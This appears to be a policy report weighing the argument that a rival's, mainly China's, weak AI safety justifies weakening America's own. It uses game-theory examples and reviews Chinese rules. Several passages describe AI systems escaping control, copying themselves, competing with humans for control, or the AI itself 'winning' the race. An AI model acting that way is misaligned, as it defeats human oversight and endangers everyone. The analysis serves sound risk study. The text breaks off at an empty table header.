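# The "race to the bottom" argument for skipping AI safety, and the case against it

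## What the argument says and who makes it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the chance that a system causes serious harm by testing it before release, building safeguards into it, protecting it from theft, or developing it more slowly. When somebody proposes to require such safety measures, politicians and company executives often answer that a rival, usually China, will not take them, and that whoever takes them alone will fall behind. In this report, "the matching argument" means the general form of that answer, that a rival's weak safety justifies weakening one's own. Critics reply that if everyone reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its standards because the others do or might, and all end up with lower standards than they would choose together.

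### American statements, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has built its AI policy around a race with China. In July 2025 the White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It likened the contest to the space race and promised to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape" (full text annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security in *Noteworthy*, 2025). It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose own rules hinder it.

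Vice President JD Vance had set the tone that February at a summit in Paris, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry in its infancy, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Spectator's *Read* headed the speech with the line people remember, that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reported that Vance, on Glenn Beck's radio show, compared an America without its edge in AI to an army that brings muskets against Chinese M-16s.

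Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made the same case in Congress. In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he called for beating China through innovation, not "European-style regulations". After the hearing, he predicted that the winner of the AI race would dominate the coming decades economically and militarily, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Democrats talk this way too. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, warning that a country behind China in AI would be behind everywhere.

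Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has framed the argument as one about safety. In a post on X, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reproduces, he wrote that the real danger lay in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

President Donald Trump gave the shortest version of the argument in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. When reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax",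 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later that month the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies mainly on auditors. In December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described Trump as bristling at anything that might hinder the industry.

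### Where the phrase comes from

"Race to the bottom" began as a complaint about American company law. A company in the United States needs a charter from a state, but it can choose any state, wherever it does business, and the state collects fees and taxes from the companies it charters. From the late 1880s New Jersey attracted companies by loosening its law, for instance by letting one company own shares in another. Delaware passed a similar law in 1899 and took over most of the chartering business after New Jersey tightened its own law in 1913. In a 1933 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The law professor William Cary called it a race for the bottom in 1974.

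Ralph Winter, another law professor, disputed this description in 1977. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company whose charter lets managers cheat them, so competition for charters should push states toward better law. Winter's mechanism works where the people who suffer from a low standard also set the price. Some AI harms meet that condition, since a business that buys an unreliable chatbot can switch to another supplier. But a cyberattack by an AI system that its developer cannot control may hit people who were never the developer's customers. This is a shared risk, a danger that falls on everyone regardless of whose system causes it, and the market does not penalize the careless developer for it.

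In AI, the worry arises both between companies and between states. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor that does not. A government can remove that fear at home by imposing the same safety requirement on all competitors, since they then all bear the same delay. No authority can do this for the United States and China, so the fear remains between states. When politicians use the matching argument against domestic regulation, they are citing a race between states as a reason to refuse the usual remedy for a race between companies.

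The race in the Action Plan is for a lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, in months or in computing power. This differs from a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards. A race for a lead does not have to lower standards. Airlines, for example, compete hard for passengers under safety rules that none of them may relax. Whether a race for a lead lowers standards in AI depends on whether the argument's premises are true.

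### The four premises

Speakers rarely give the argument in full. It runs as follows:

1. The rival is building the same technology with weaker safeguards and will not stop.
2. Our own restraint would not make the world much safer.
3. Safety measures cost us speed that matters.
4. Falling behind is worse than the added risk.

Therefore, we should loosen our safeguards.

In September 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, stated the end of premise 1 and part of premise 2. He rejected the hope that restraint will spread, saying in remarks that appear in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. The rest of premise 2 is that the danger will come from the rival's laboratories whatever we do in ours. Cruz has put this most bluntly, saying that if there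 must be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

Premise 3 is about speed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, praised Trump for rescinding Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had hobbled American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Cruz argues that the American and European economies were about equal when Bill Clinton took office, that America then regulated the internet lightly and Europe heavily, and that the American economy is now 50% larger. This is weak evidence for the premise. Cruz himself also credits shale gas, so it is unclear how much light regulation contributed, and rules for internet commerce are a poor guide to how long it takes to test a dangerous model.

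Supporters of premise 4 disagree about what one loses by falling behind. Vance has weapons in mind. In a September 2025 hearing statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*), Senator Cruz feared a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks that Amodei shares the fear of authoritarian power but that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta see the race mainly as an economic one. The difference matters a great deal because lost market share is a weak reason to risk catastrophe, much weaker than permanent subordination to a dictatorship would be.

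Critics should take Bessent's version most seriously, because even someone who cared only about safety could accept it. On this view, if a careless state builds the most powerful systems first, it will decide how the world uses them and what limits apply, and a careful state that slowed down will have given up its say. Keeping the lead would therefore be a safety measure, perhaps the most important one.

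A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Take any single safety measure. Let *B* be the harm it prevents, given that the rival carries on as before. Let *T* be the months of lead it costs, and *V* the harm that comes with each lost month. The matching argument recommends dropping the measure when

*T* × *V* > *B*.

Premise 1 fixes the rival's conduct. Premise 2 makes *B* small, premise 3 makes *T* large enough to matter, and premise 4 makes *V* large enough for the left side to exceed the right. The formula is crude, in particular because *V* is unlikely to be constant. The month in which the rival draws level may matter far more than the first month of a long lead. Vance told Beck that the American lead was probably 12 months and perhaps two years. The gap in computing power looks wide. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that the United States has 74 per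 cent of the world's total.

Even if the formula is crude, it shows how the matching argument differs from another that people often make alongside it. Someone who believes that AI catastrophe is a hoax sets that part of *B* at zero, so any drawback is reason enough to drop a measure against catastrophe, whatever China does. Trump's "hoax" post and his remark about winning are therefore different arguments, and the second matters only to people who reject the first.

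### Three conclusions

*B* and *T* vary between measures, so the premises can hold for one measure and fail for another. Yet public debate tends to treat three different conclusions as one: that we should not stop alone, that we should not accept rules that slow us, and that we should skip safety.

The argument against stopping alone needs only modest premises. A halt shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts, so premise 3 is true almost by definition. Premise 1 can be reduced to the claim that the rival will continue, whether or not its safeguards are worse than ours, and premise 4 to the claim that losing the lead altogether is worse than continuing with care. Many people who worry about AI accept this argument, including Amodei, who wants developers to slow down, but only as far as the American lead over China allows. Others do not, including Representative Greg Casar, a Texas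 Democrat. He wants a pause on the most advanced systems while Washington seeks a verifiable treaty with Beijing, and he expects an American pause to slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones.

The argument needs more support when it is used to oppose rules. The Frontier Act, a bill of July 2026, would require audits of AI developers according to their revenue and resources. An audit does not stop development, so the delay it causes has to be measured rather than assumed. An opponent has to show that the delay is long enough to matter against a lead of a year or more, and that a somewhat shorter lead, with America still in front, is worse than the risk the audits would have caught. For premise 2 to hold, the rule must also prevent little harm even when it covers every American company at once.

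The White House, Vance and Cruz defend this conclusion, but none of them explicitly draws the further one. In the Action Plan, the White House also proposed research into interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does) and the control of AI systems, along with government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks. Vance added in Paris that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025), though people quote this less often than his remark about hand-wringing. Cruz's bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules if they take responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers. Cruz insisted that this was no "free pass". In another of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* releases, he granted that rapid development carries some risks but described proposed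 guardrails as "pseudo-regulations disguised as safety measures". If he is right, blocking those rules would reduce safety very little, because they offered little protection to begin with. This is a serious reply, but its defenders have to show that it holds for each rule they want to block.

Skipping safety is even harder to justify. The inequality then has to hold even for measures that take only days or that engineers can carry out alongside other work. Premise 2 also has to cover our own accidents, because a system that fails in an American hospital or power grid does its damage there, whatever China is doing. The closest thing to an official endorsement is a January 2026 Pentagon memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. He was not writing about doing without alignment, which means making an AI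 system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

Biden's officials believed in the race and still required safety measures. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, and the administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips to protect the American lead. Biden also signed the executive order that Trump later rescinded, which included basic safety reporting requirements. The two administrations agreed on much of premises 1 and 4, but disagreed on premise 3 and on whether to protect the American lead by holding China back or by lifting burdens at home.

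The three conclusions blur partly because people speak loosely. On September 13 Trump said that "we can put guardrails" on AI; on September 14, by MeriTalk's account, he wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. But opposing rules can also lead to neglecting safety in practice. Without rules, safety depends on what each company chooses to do, and competition pushes companies to do less. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race gives laboratories a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Cruz answers that existing law on negligence and consumer protection still applies to AI. Sacks, replying to the executives who wanted a slower pace, said they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Yet companies that doubt one another's word face the same problem that Guthrie sees between America and China.

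### Who gains from the argument

Companies have for years cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025, when Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the head of one technology trade group called the ban important to the race. Congress dropped the ban, but the campaign continued, with the Meta-funded American Edge Project advertising on television and Facebook about the need to protect America's edge. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's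 Greg Brockman have since launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it believes would help China gain superiority in AI.

Transformer, which gathered most of this record, also describes cases where the link to China looks like salesmanship. As early as 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Companies also use the same race to justify opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology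 with the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports. Each recommends what it believes is the way to beat China, so at least one must be mistaken.

This is good evidence that the argument is useful to the people who make it, but not that it is false. A company that stands to gain from weaker rules would warn about China whether or not the warning was true, so its warning is weak evidence either way. The premises need checking against other evidence. Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers" with legitimate concerns. Business leaders also disagree about the argument. At a Texas festival in September 2026, Representative Jodey Arrington argued from the need to beat China. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called the argument false.

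People on several sides of the debate have also had their motives questioned. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has paid for work at two research institutes that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Vance warned in Paris that restrictions would benefit incumbents, which would make a large company's support for regulation as suspect as its opposition. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI backed a slower pace in September 2026, they seemed to be speaking against their own commercial interest, which would normally make them more credible. Trump instead took it as grounds for doubt, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. An Atlantic Council fellow cited by The News International says Chinese state media attribute Amodei's warnings to a "cold war playbook".

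## When a rival's carelessness makes carelessness pay

The matching argument starts with a claim about the rival and ends with advice for us. Whether the advice follows depends on how one side's choice changes what the other side stands to gain, which game theory studies. A player's payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to that player. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. Neither player can then gain by changing alone, even if the outcome is bad for both.

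### A worked example

Two states are trying to build the same powerful AI system. Each must decide whether to be careful or careless without knowing the other's decision. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is careless, it moves faster and wins 80% of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 5% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was careless. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 100 and the loser gets 0. If there is a disaster, both get −*X*, whoever caused it. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning works the same way with others.

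A state that stays careful while its rival is careless wins 20% of the time, and 95% of its wins are safe, so it expects 0.20 × 0.95 × 100 = 19 from the prize. A disaster may come from its own system (0.20 × 0.05, or 1%) or, much more likely, from its rival's (0.80 × 0.30, or 24%). The total risk is 25%, so the state's expected payoff is 19 − 0.25*X*. The same steps give the payoffs in the other three cases.

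| A state's expected payoff | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| State careful | 47.5 − 0.05*X* | 19 − 0.25*X* |
| State careless | 56 − 0.25*X* | 35 − 0.30*X* |

Suppose the rival is careless. If the state becomes careless too, its expected gain from the prize rises from 19 to 35, an increase of 16. The risk of disaster also rises from 25% to 30%, which adds 0.05*X* to its expected loss. Carelessness is therefore the best reply only if 0.05*X* is less than 16, which means *X* is below 320.

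If the rival is careful, being careless gains only 8.5 (from 47.5 to 56) and raises the risk from 5% to 25%. Carelessness is then worthwhile only if 0.20*X* is less than 8.5, so *X* must be below 42.5.

These are two instances of the inequality *T* × *V* > *B*. The gains of 16 and 8.5 are what a state gives up in the race by taking care, and 0.05*X* and 0.20*X* are the harm that care prevents. The threshold is much higher against a careless rival mainly because that rival has already created most of the danger, so a state's own care removes only five percentage points of risk, compared with twenty when the rival is careful.

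### When the rival's conduct matters

If *X* is below 42.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by being careless, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were careful. At *X* = 20, a state facing a careful rival expects 46.5 if it is careful and 51 if it is careless. A state facing a careless rival expects 14 if it is careful and 29 if it is careless. So both turn careless, and each expects 29 instead of 46.5. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this kind of game at the research organisation RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*).

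When *X* is between 42.5 and 320, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each state now does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are careless. At *X* = 200, two careful states expect 37.5 each. Two careless states expect −25 each, but a state that turned careful alone would do even worse, at −31.

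When *X* is above 320, a state does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. At *X* = 400, a state facing a careless rival expects −81 if it is careful and −85 if it is careless.

The matching argument is valid in some conditions, but the rival's carelessness changes a state's best choice only in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would cut corners even against a perfectly careful rival, so a politician who says "we would be careful if China were" has misdescribed the incentives. Above 320, care is best whatever the rival does. Anyone who places the AI race in the middle range, where it is a stag hunt, has to accept that good evidence of a careful rival would make care the right choice for us too.

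Many people nevertheless assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes it one by defining each state's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out disaster, which amounts to setting *X* at zero. In the worked example, *X* below 42.5 means that a disaster is less than half as bad as victory is good, which may be true of an embarrassing product failure but hardly of a catastrophe.

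A state rarely knows what its rival will do, so in the stag hunt it has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. At *X* = 100, being careful is the better choice if the state thinks that likelihood is at least 49%. The threshold drops to 16% at *X* = 200 and 2% at *X* = 300. Distrust alone therefore doesn't justify carelessness. The worse the disaster, the more certain a state must be that its rival will be careless before carelessness is the better choice.

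States also choose more than once. If they can watch each other and respond, the threat of future carelessness can keep both careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end the game and remove that threat. In their model, care is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

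### When losing is itself a harm

Supporters of the matching argument can object that losing is worth less than zero. Lawfare reports that Vance has warned that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Suppose, then, that losing is worth −100 and winning is worth 100.

Carelessness now has a second benefit, since it makes defeat less likely. Against a careless rival, the chance of losing to a system that works safely falls from 56% to 35%. This is worth 21 points and raises the total gain from 16 to 37. The risk still rises by five percentage points, so the threshold becomes 37 ÷ 0.05 = 740. Against a careful rival, the total gain is also 37, but the risk rises by 20 percentage points, so the threshold becomes 37 ÷ 0.20 = 185.

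Fear of losing thus widens the conditions in which carelessness pays. It also raises the amount of trust that a careful state needs:

| Cost of disaster (*X*) | Trust needed if losing is worth 0 | Trust needed if losing costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | carelessness always pays |
| 100 | 49% | carelessness always pays |
| 200 | 16% | 90% |
| 300 | 2% | 49% |
| 400 | care always pays | 28% |

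This is the best case for the matching argument. Two governments could agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and still respond differently to the same rival because one fears defeat more.

Some people dread defeat as much as disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who reason in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI in order not to fall behind. In the worked example, if losing is exactly as bad as disaster, carelessness is the best choice whatever the rival does, however large *X* is. If losing and disaster are both so bad that the prize hardly counts, disaster has to be more than 1.4 times as bad as losing before two careful states can trust each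 other, and more than 4.2 times as bad before care is the best reply to a careless rival.

During the Second World War, when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites him as an extreme case, but a state could reach the same conclusion without sharing his concern for mankind if it recognized that its own citizens would die too.

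Fear of losing to a rival gives a state no reason to build if both sides have paused. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, describes a game in which each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, neither wins or loses. A state that breaks the pause wins the prize if its system obeys it and suffers disaster if not. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, breaking the pause is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster passes 10%. How bad it would be to lose does not affect this calculation, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not building. But when both sides build carefully, each still loses half the time, so each is still tempted to cut corners.

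*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is a reply to Hunter Ash, who believes that nothing can stop the race. Ash argued that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has secretly built a working system. The 50% figure is correct only if doom is no worse than victory is good, which few people believe. Ash's fear of a secret project is harder to answer. The harm from losing the race raises the confidence each side needs that the other has stopped, though it does not turn the build-or-pause game into a prisoner's dilemma. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any treaty to pause unstable because a country could too easily break out of it and reach a decisive advantage.

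### Changing the assumptions

Several features of the example affect the result more than the exact numbers do, including the assumption that a disaster hits both sides. Suppose instead that it hits only the side whose system causes it, as when a faulty system shuts down its owner's power grid. A careful state then has little to fear from a careless rival's accidents, while its own carelessness does it more harm. The threshold falls from 320 to about 114 against a careless rival, but only from 42.5 to 39.5 against a careful one. The matching argument is therefore much weaker for accidents that harm only the side that causes them than for shared risks, though competition can still tempt both sides to cut corners.

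*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a similar temptation in a model where unsafe developers risk a setback themselves. When the prize is close and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone does better with safety if the risk of a setback is above 33%. But developers who copy whatever succeeds turn to safety only above 78%, so rules would help between those figures. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone, because the benefits of finishing sooner exceed the losses from setbacks. This is a fair challenge to the worked example, in which two careless states gain nothing from arriving sooner. If haste brought both of them cures and wealth sooner, mild risks might be worth taking. But that would be a reason to hurry whatever China did, which is different from the matching argument.

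Another assumption is that care lowers a state's chance of winning. This may not be true for a state with a long enough lead. Suppose the leader wins 80% of the time whether it is careful or careless. If it wins safely 76% of the time with care and only 56% without, care is better even if *X* is zero. The rival may still gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "subversion" for a situation in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The frontrunner then has no reason to copy the laggard's carelessness.

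This result is awkward for politicians who say both that America is far ahead and that it has no time for safety measures. They can reply that a state which keeps giving up parts of its lead for safety will eventually have none left, and Roussel and colleagues do find the pressure to race strongest when the two sides are nearly level. That is a reason to limit how much of its lead a state gives up, but not to refuse a measure that would take three weeks of a twelve-month lead.

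The example also assumes that winning is good for the winner. Katja Grace (2026) questions this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, which imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. People who see laboratories rushing to build AI conclude that the laboratories must be in a race. Grace replies that people can compete even when it is not in their interest, just as chess champions may play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In a 2023 TIME article, she argued that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to come out ahead, but the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

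In the worked example, both thresholds shrink in proportion to the prize, and if the prize has negative value, carelessness is never the better choice. Both results assume that losing is harmless. Suppose instead that winning is worth −50 to the winner, and a rival's victory is worth −100 to us. Carelessness is then still the best reply to a careless rival for any *X* below 260. Grace's image is therefore a stronger argument against carelessness driven by greed for the prize than against carelessness driven by fear of the rival.

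A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that whoever loses the race will be at the mercy of either the winner or an AI that nobody controls, so a player can only compete as hard as possible or find a way to stop the whole race. This would follow if rushing had no effect on whether the winner could control its AI. If rushing makes loss of control more likely, a player could also keep competing while checking its system for danger.

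### When shared ruin cancels out

The strongest claim for racing is that a shared disaster, however terrible, deters nobody. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives it as follows. Let *p* be the chance that the first AGI is safe, *G* the value of being first with a safe one, and *K* the cost of deploying it. If second place is worth nothing, the side that deploys first expects

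*pG* − (1 − *p*)*X* − *K*,

and the side that waits expects

−(1 − *p*)*X*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and going first is better whenever *pG* is greater than *K*, however bad the disaster would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a state deploys even though its expected payoff is negative, and this region grows as *X* grows. An article published by the Lowy Institute applies the idea to Washington and Beijing. According to the article, nobody would build a product for an ordinary market if it had a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might do so if the prize were the world and the alternative were certain defeat.

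Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first avoids the war its strike might start, so the worse that war would be, the more reluctant the state is to strike. In Tan's account of the AGI race, a state that waits gets no such protection, because its rival's system can ruin it just as thoroughly.

The worked example contains something like a suicide region. At *X* = 200, two careless states each expect −25, and either would do worse by becoming careful alone. To that extent Tan is right that fear of a rival can make a ruinous race rational. But the size of the disaster still matters in the example, because one state's care lowers the total risk from 30% to 25%. If care lowered it by only one point, the threshold would rise from 320 to 1,600. If care made no difference to the risk, there would be no threshold, and carelessness would be the better choice however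 terrible the disaster. Tan gets this result by assuming that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether a state deploys or waits. The derivation is valid, but it depends on the most disputed premise of the matching argument, that our restraint would not make the world safer.

Abraham and colleagues assume something similar, since in their model the full cost of disaster falls on both countries as soon as either one accelerates. A country therefore always does best to accelerate if its rival does. But their model also includes a world in which mutual care is stable, because neither country has accelerated yet. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the countries in their model choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it. In stag hunt terms, Tan describes two states stuck in the bad equilibrium. Neither can leave it on its own, but they may still be able to leave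 it together.

The cancellation also fails if one side is safer than the other. Tan notes that developers often justify speed by saying that their rivals are less careful, so their own victory would lower the risk. This resembles Bessent's version of the matching argument, and the worked example partly supports it. If a careful state leaves the race to a careless rival, the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 30%. But the risk is also 30% if the state stays in and becomes careless too. Bessent's reasoning therefore supports staying in the race with safeguards intact, but not dropping them to win, because the state's victory would then be no safer than its rival's.

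Katzke and Futerman give a simpler case of rational fear. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with an equally bad result, whether the system escapes control or China uses it to dominate. A government that cares about survival will build. But the 20% is an estimate of what China will do, which depends partly on what China expects America to do. If inspections or an agreement brought the figure below 10%, the same government would hold back. They therefore treat the race as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma".

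### Arms races and security dilemmas

In an arms race, each side builds more or better weapons in response to the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple nuclear example. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country that has one while its enemy does not can take 2 from it. If both build, each has paid 1 and gained nothing. This is wasteful, but neither side has to build its bombs carelessly. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, the standard of care falls. The competitors may be states, as in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), or companies, as in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

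A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is often true of AI, because a system that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's. A security dilemma can drive an arms race, a race to the bottom, or both, and can also lead to attacks on the rival's programme. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between America and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both more growth.

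*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race, but warns that belief in one may lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that America and China are in a full race to superintelligence, but fear that talk of a race could provoke a real one. They see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

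The stag hunt shows how talk could have that effect. At *X* = 200, with losing worth zero, a government should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other side will be careful is above 16%. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that America will be careful. If speeches about winning at any cost lower that estimate to 10%, carelessness becomes Beijing's best reply, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

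## Whether the rival is as careless as claimed

Premise 1 is that the rival is building the same technology with weaker safeguards and will not stop. The rival people have in mind is nearly always China. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks China is to be careful, so it needs to know what Chinese law requires and what Chinese laboratories do.

### What Chinese law requires

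A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment before launch. It must also label AI-generated content, record where its training data came from, and make its model refuse certain requests. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists these duties and the penalties in an appendix. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service, remove it from app stores or revoke the company's licence, and offenders can go to prison.

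No federal law requires an American company to do the same before it releases a chatbot. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release.

The Chinese rules have a large gap. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public, not systems that a company uses only in its own laboratory, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without an assessment.

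### What the rules aim at

Developers follow a technical standard when they carry out the assessment. The standard is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its obligations. The 2024 version listed 31 risks. Eight were violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and most of the others concerned discrimination, unfair business practices and people's legal rights. Developers had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering the list, and at least 90% of the answers they sampled had to be acceptable. The list did not include the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developer's control.

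Chinese developers take the political part of their country's AI rules seriously. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese. A government that can enforce censorship could also make companies test for dangerous capabilities, but China has not yet done so. According to the Future of Life Institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks, the dangers that come with the most capable models. The US Congress has not passed such a law either, though California, New York and Illinois have.

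China's official guidance goes further than its binding rules. TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator, has published a new edition of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces loss of control through the first two editions. The 2024 edition already included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 edition, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content.

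The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of this, and that people must watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework makes innovation the first priority, so it isn't a plan to slow down, and it isn't law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies, in an interview with the China Central Television programme News 1+1 that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

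Firmer rules may follow. In a May 2026 policy, officials told developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as only a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Chinese officials clearly know about catastrophic risks, but the rules they enforce mostly address other issues.

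### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and that nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested others in private. The total also includes models from as far back as 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests, and the figures include no American companies for comparison.

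The Future of Life Institute has compared the two countries. It gave seven experts the same kinds of evidence on each company, collected up to 3 June 2026, and averaged their grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
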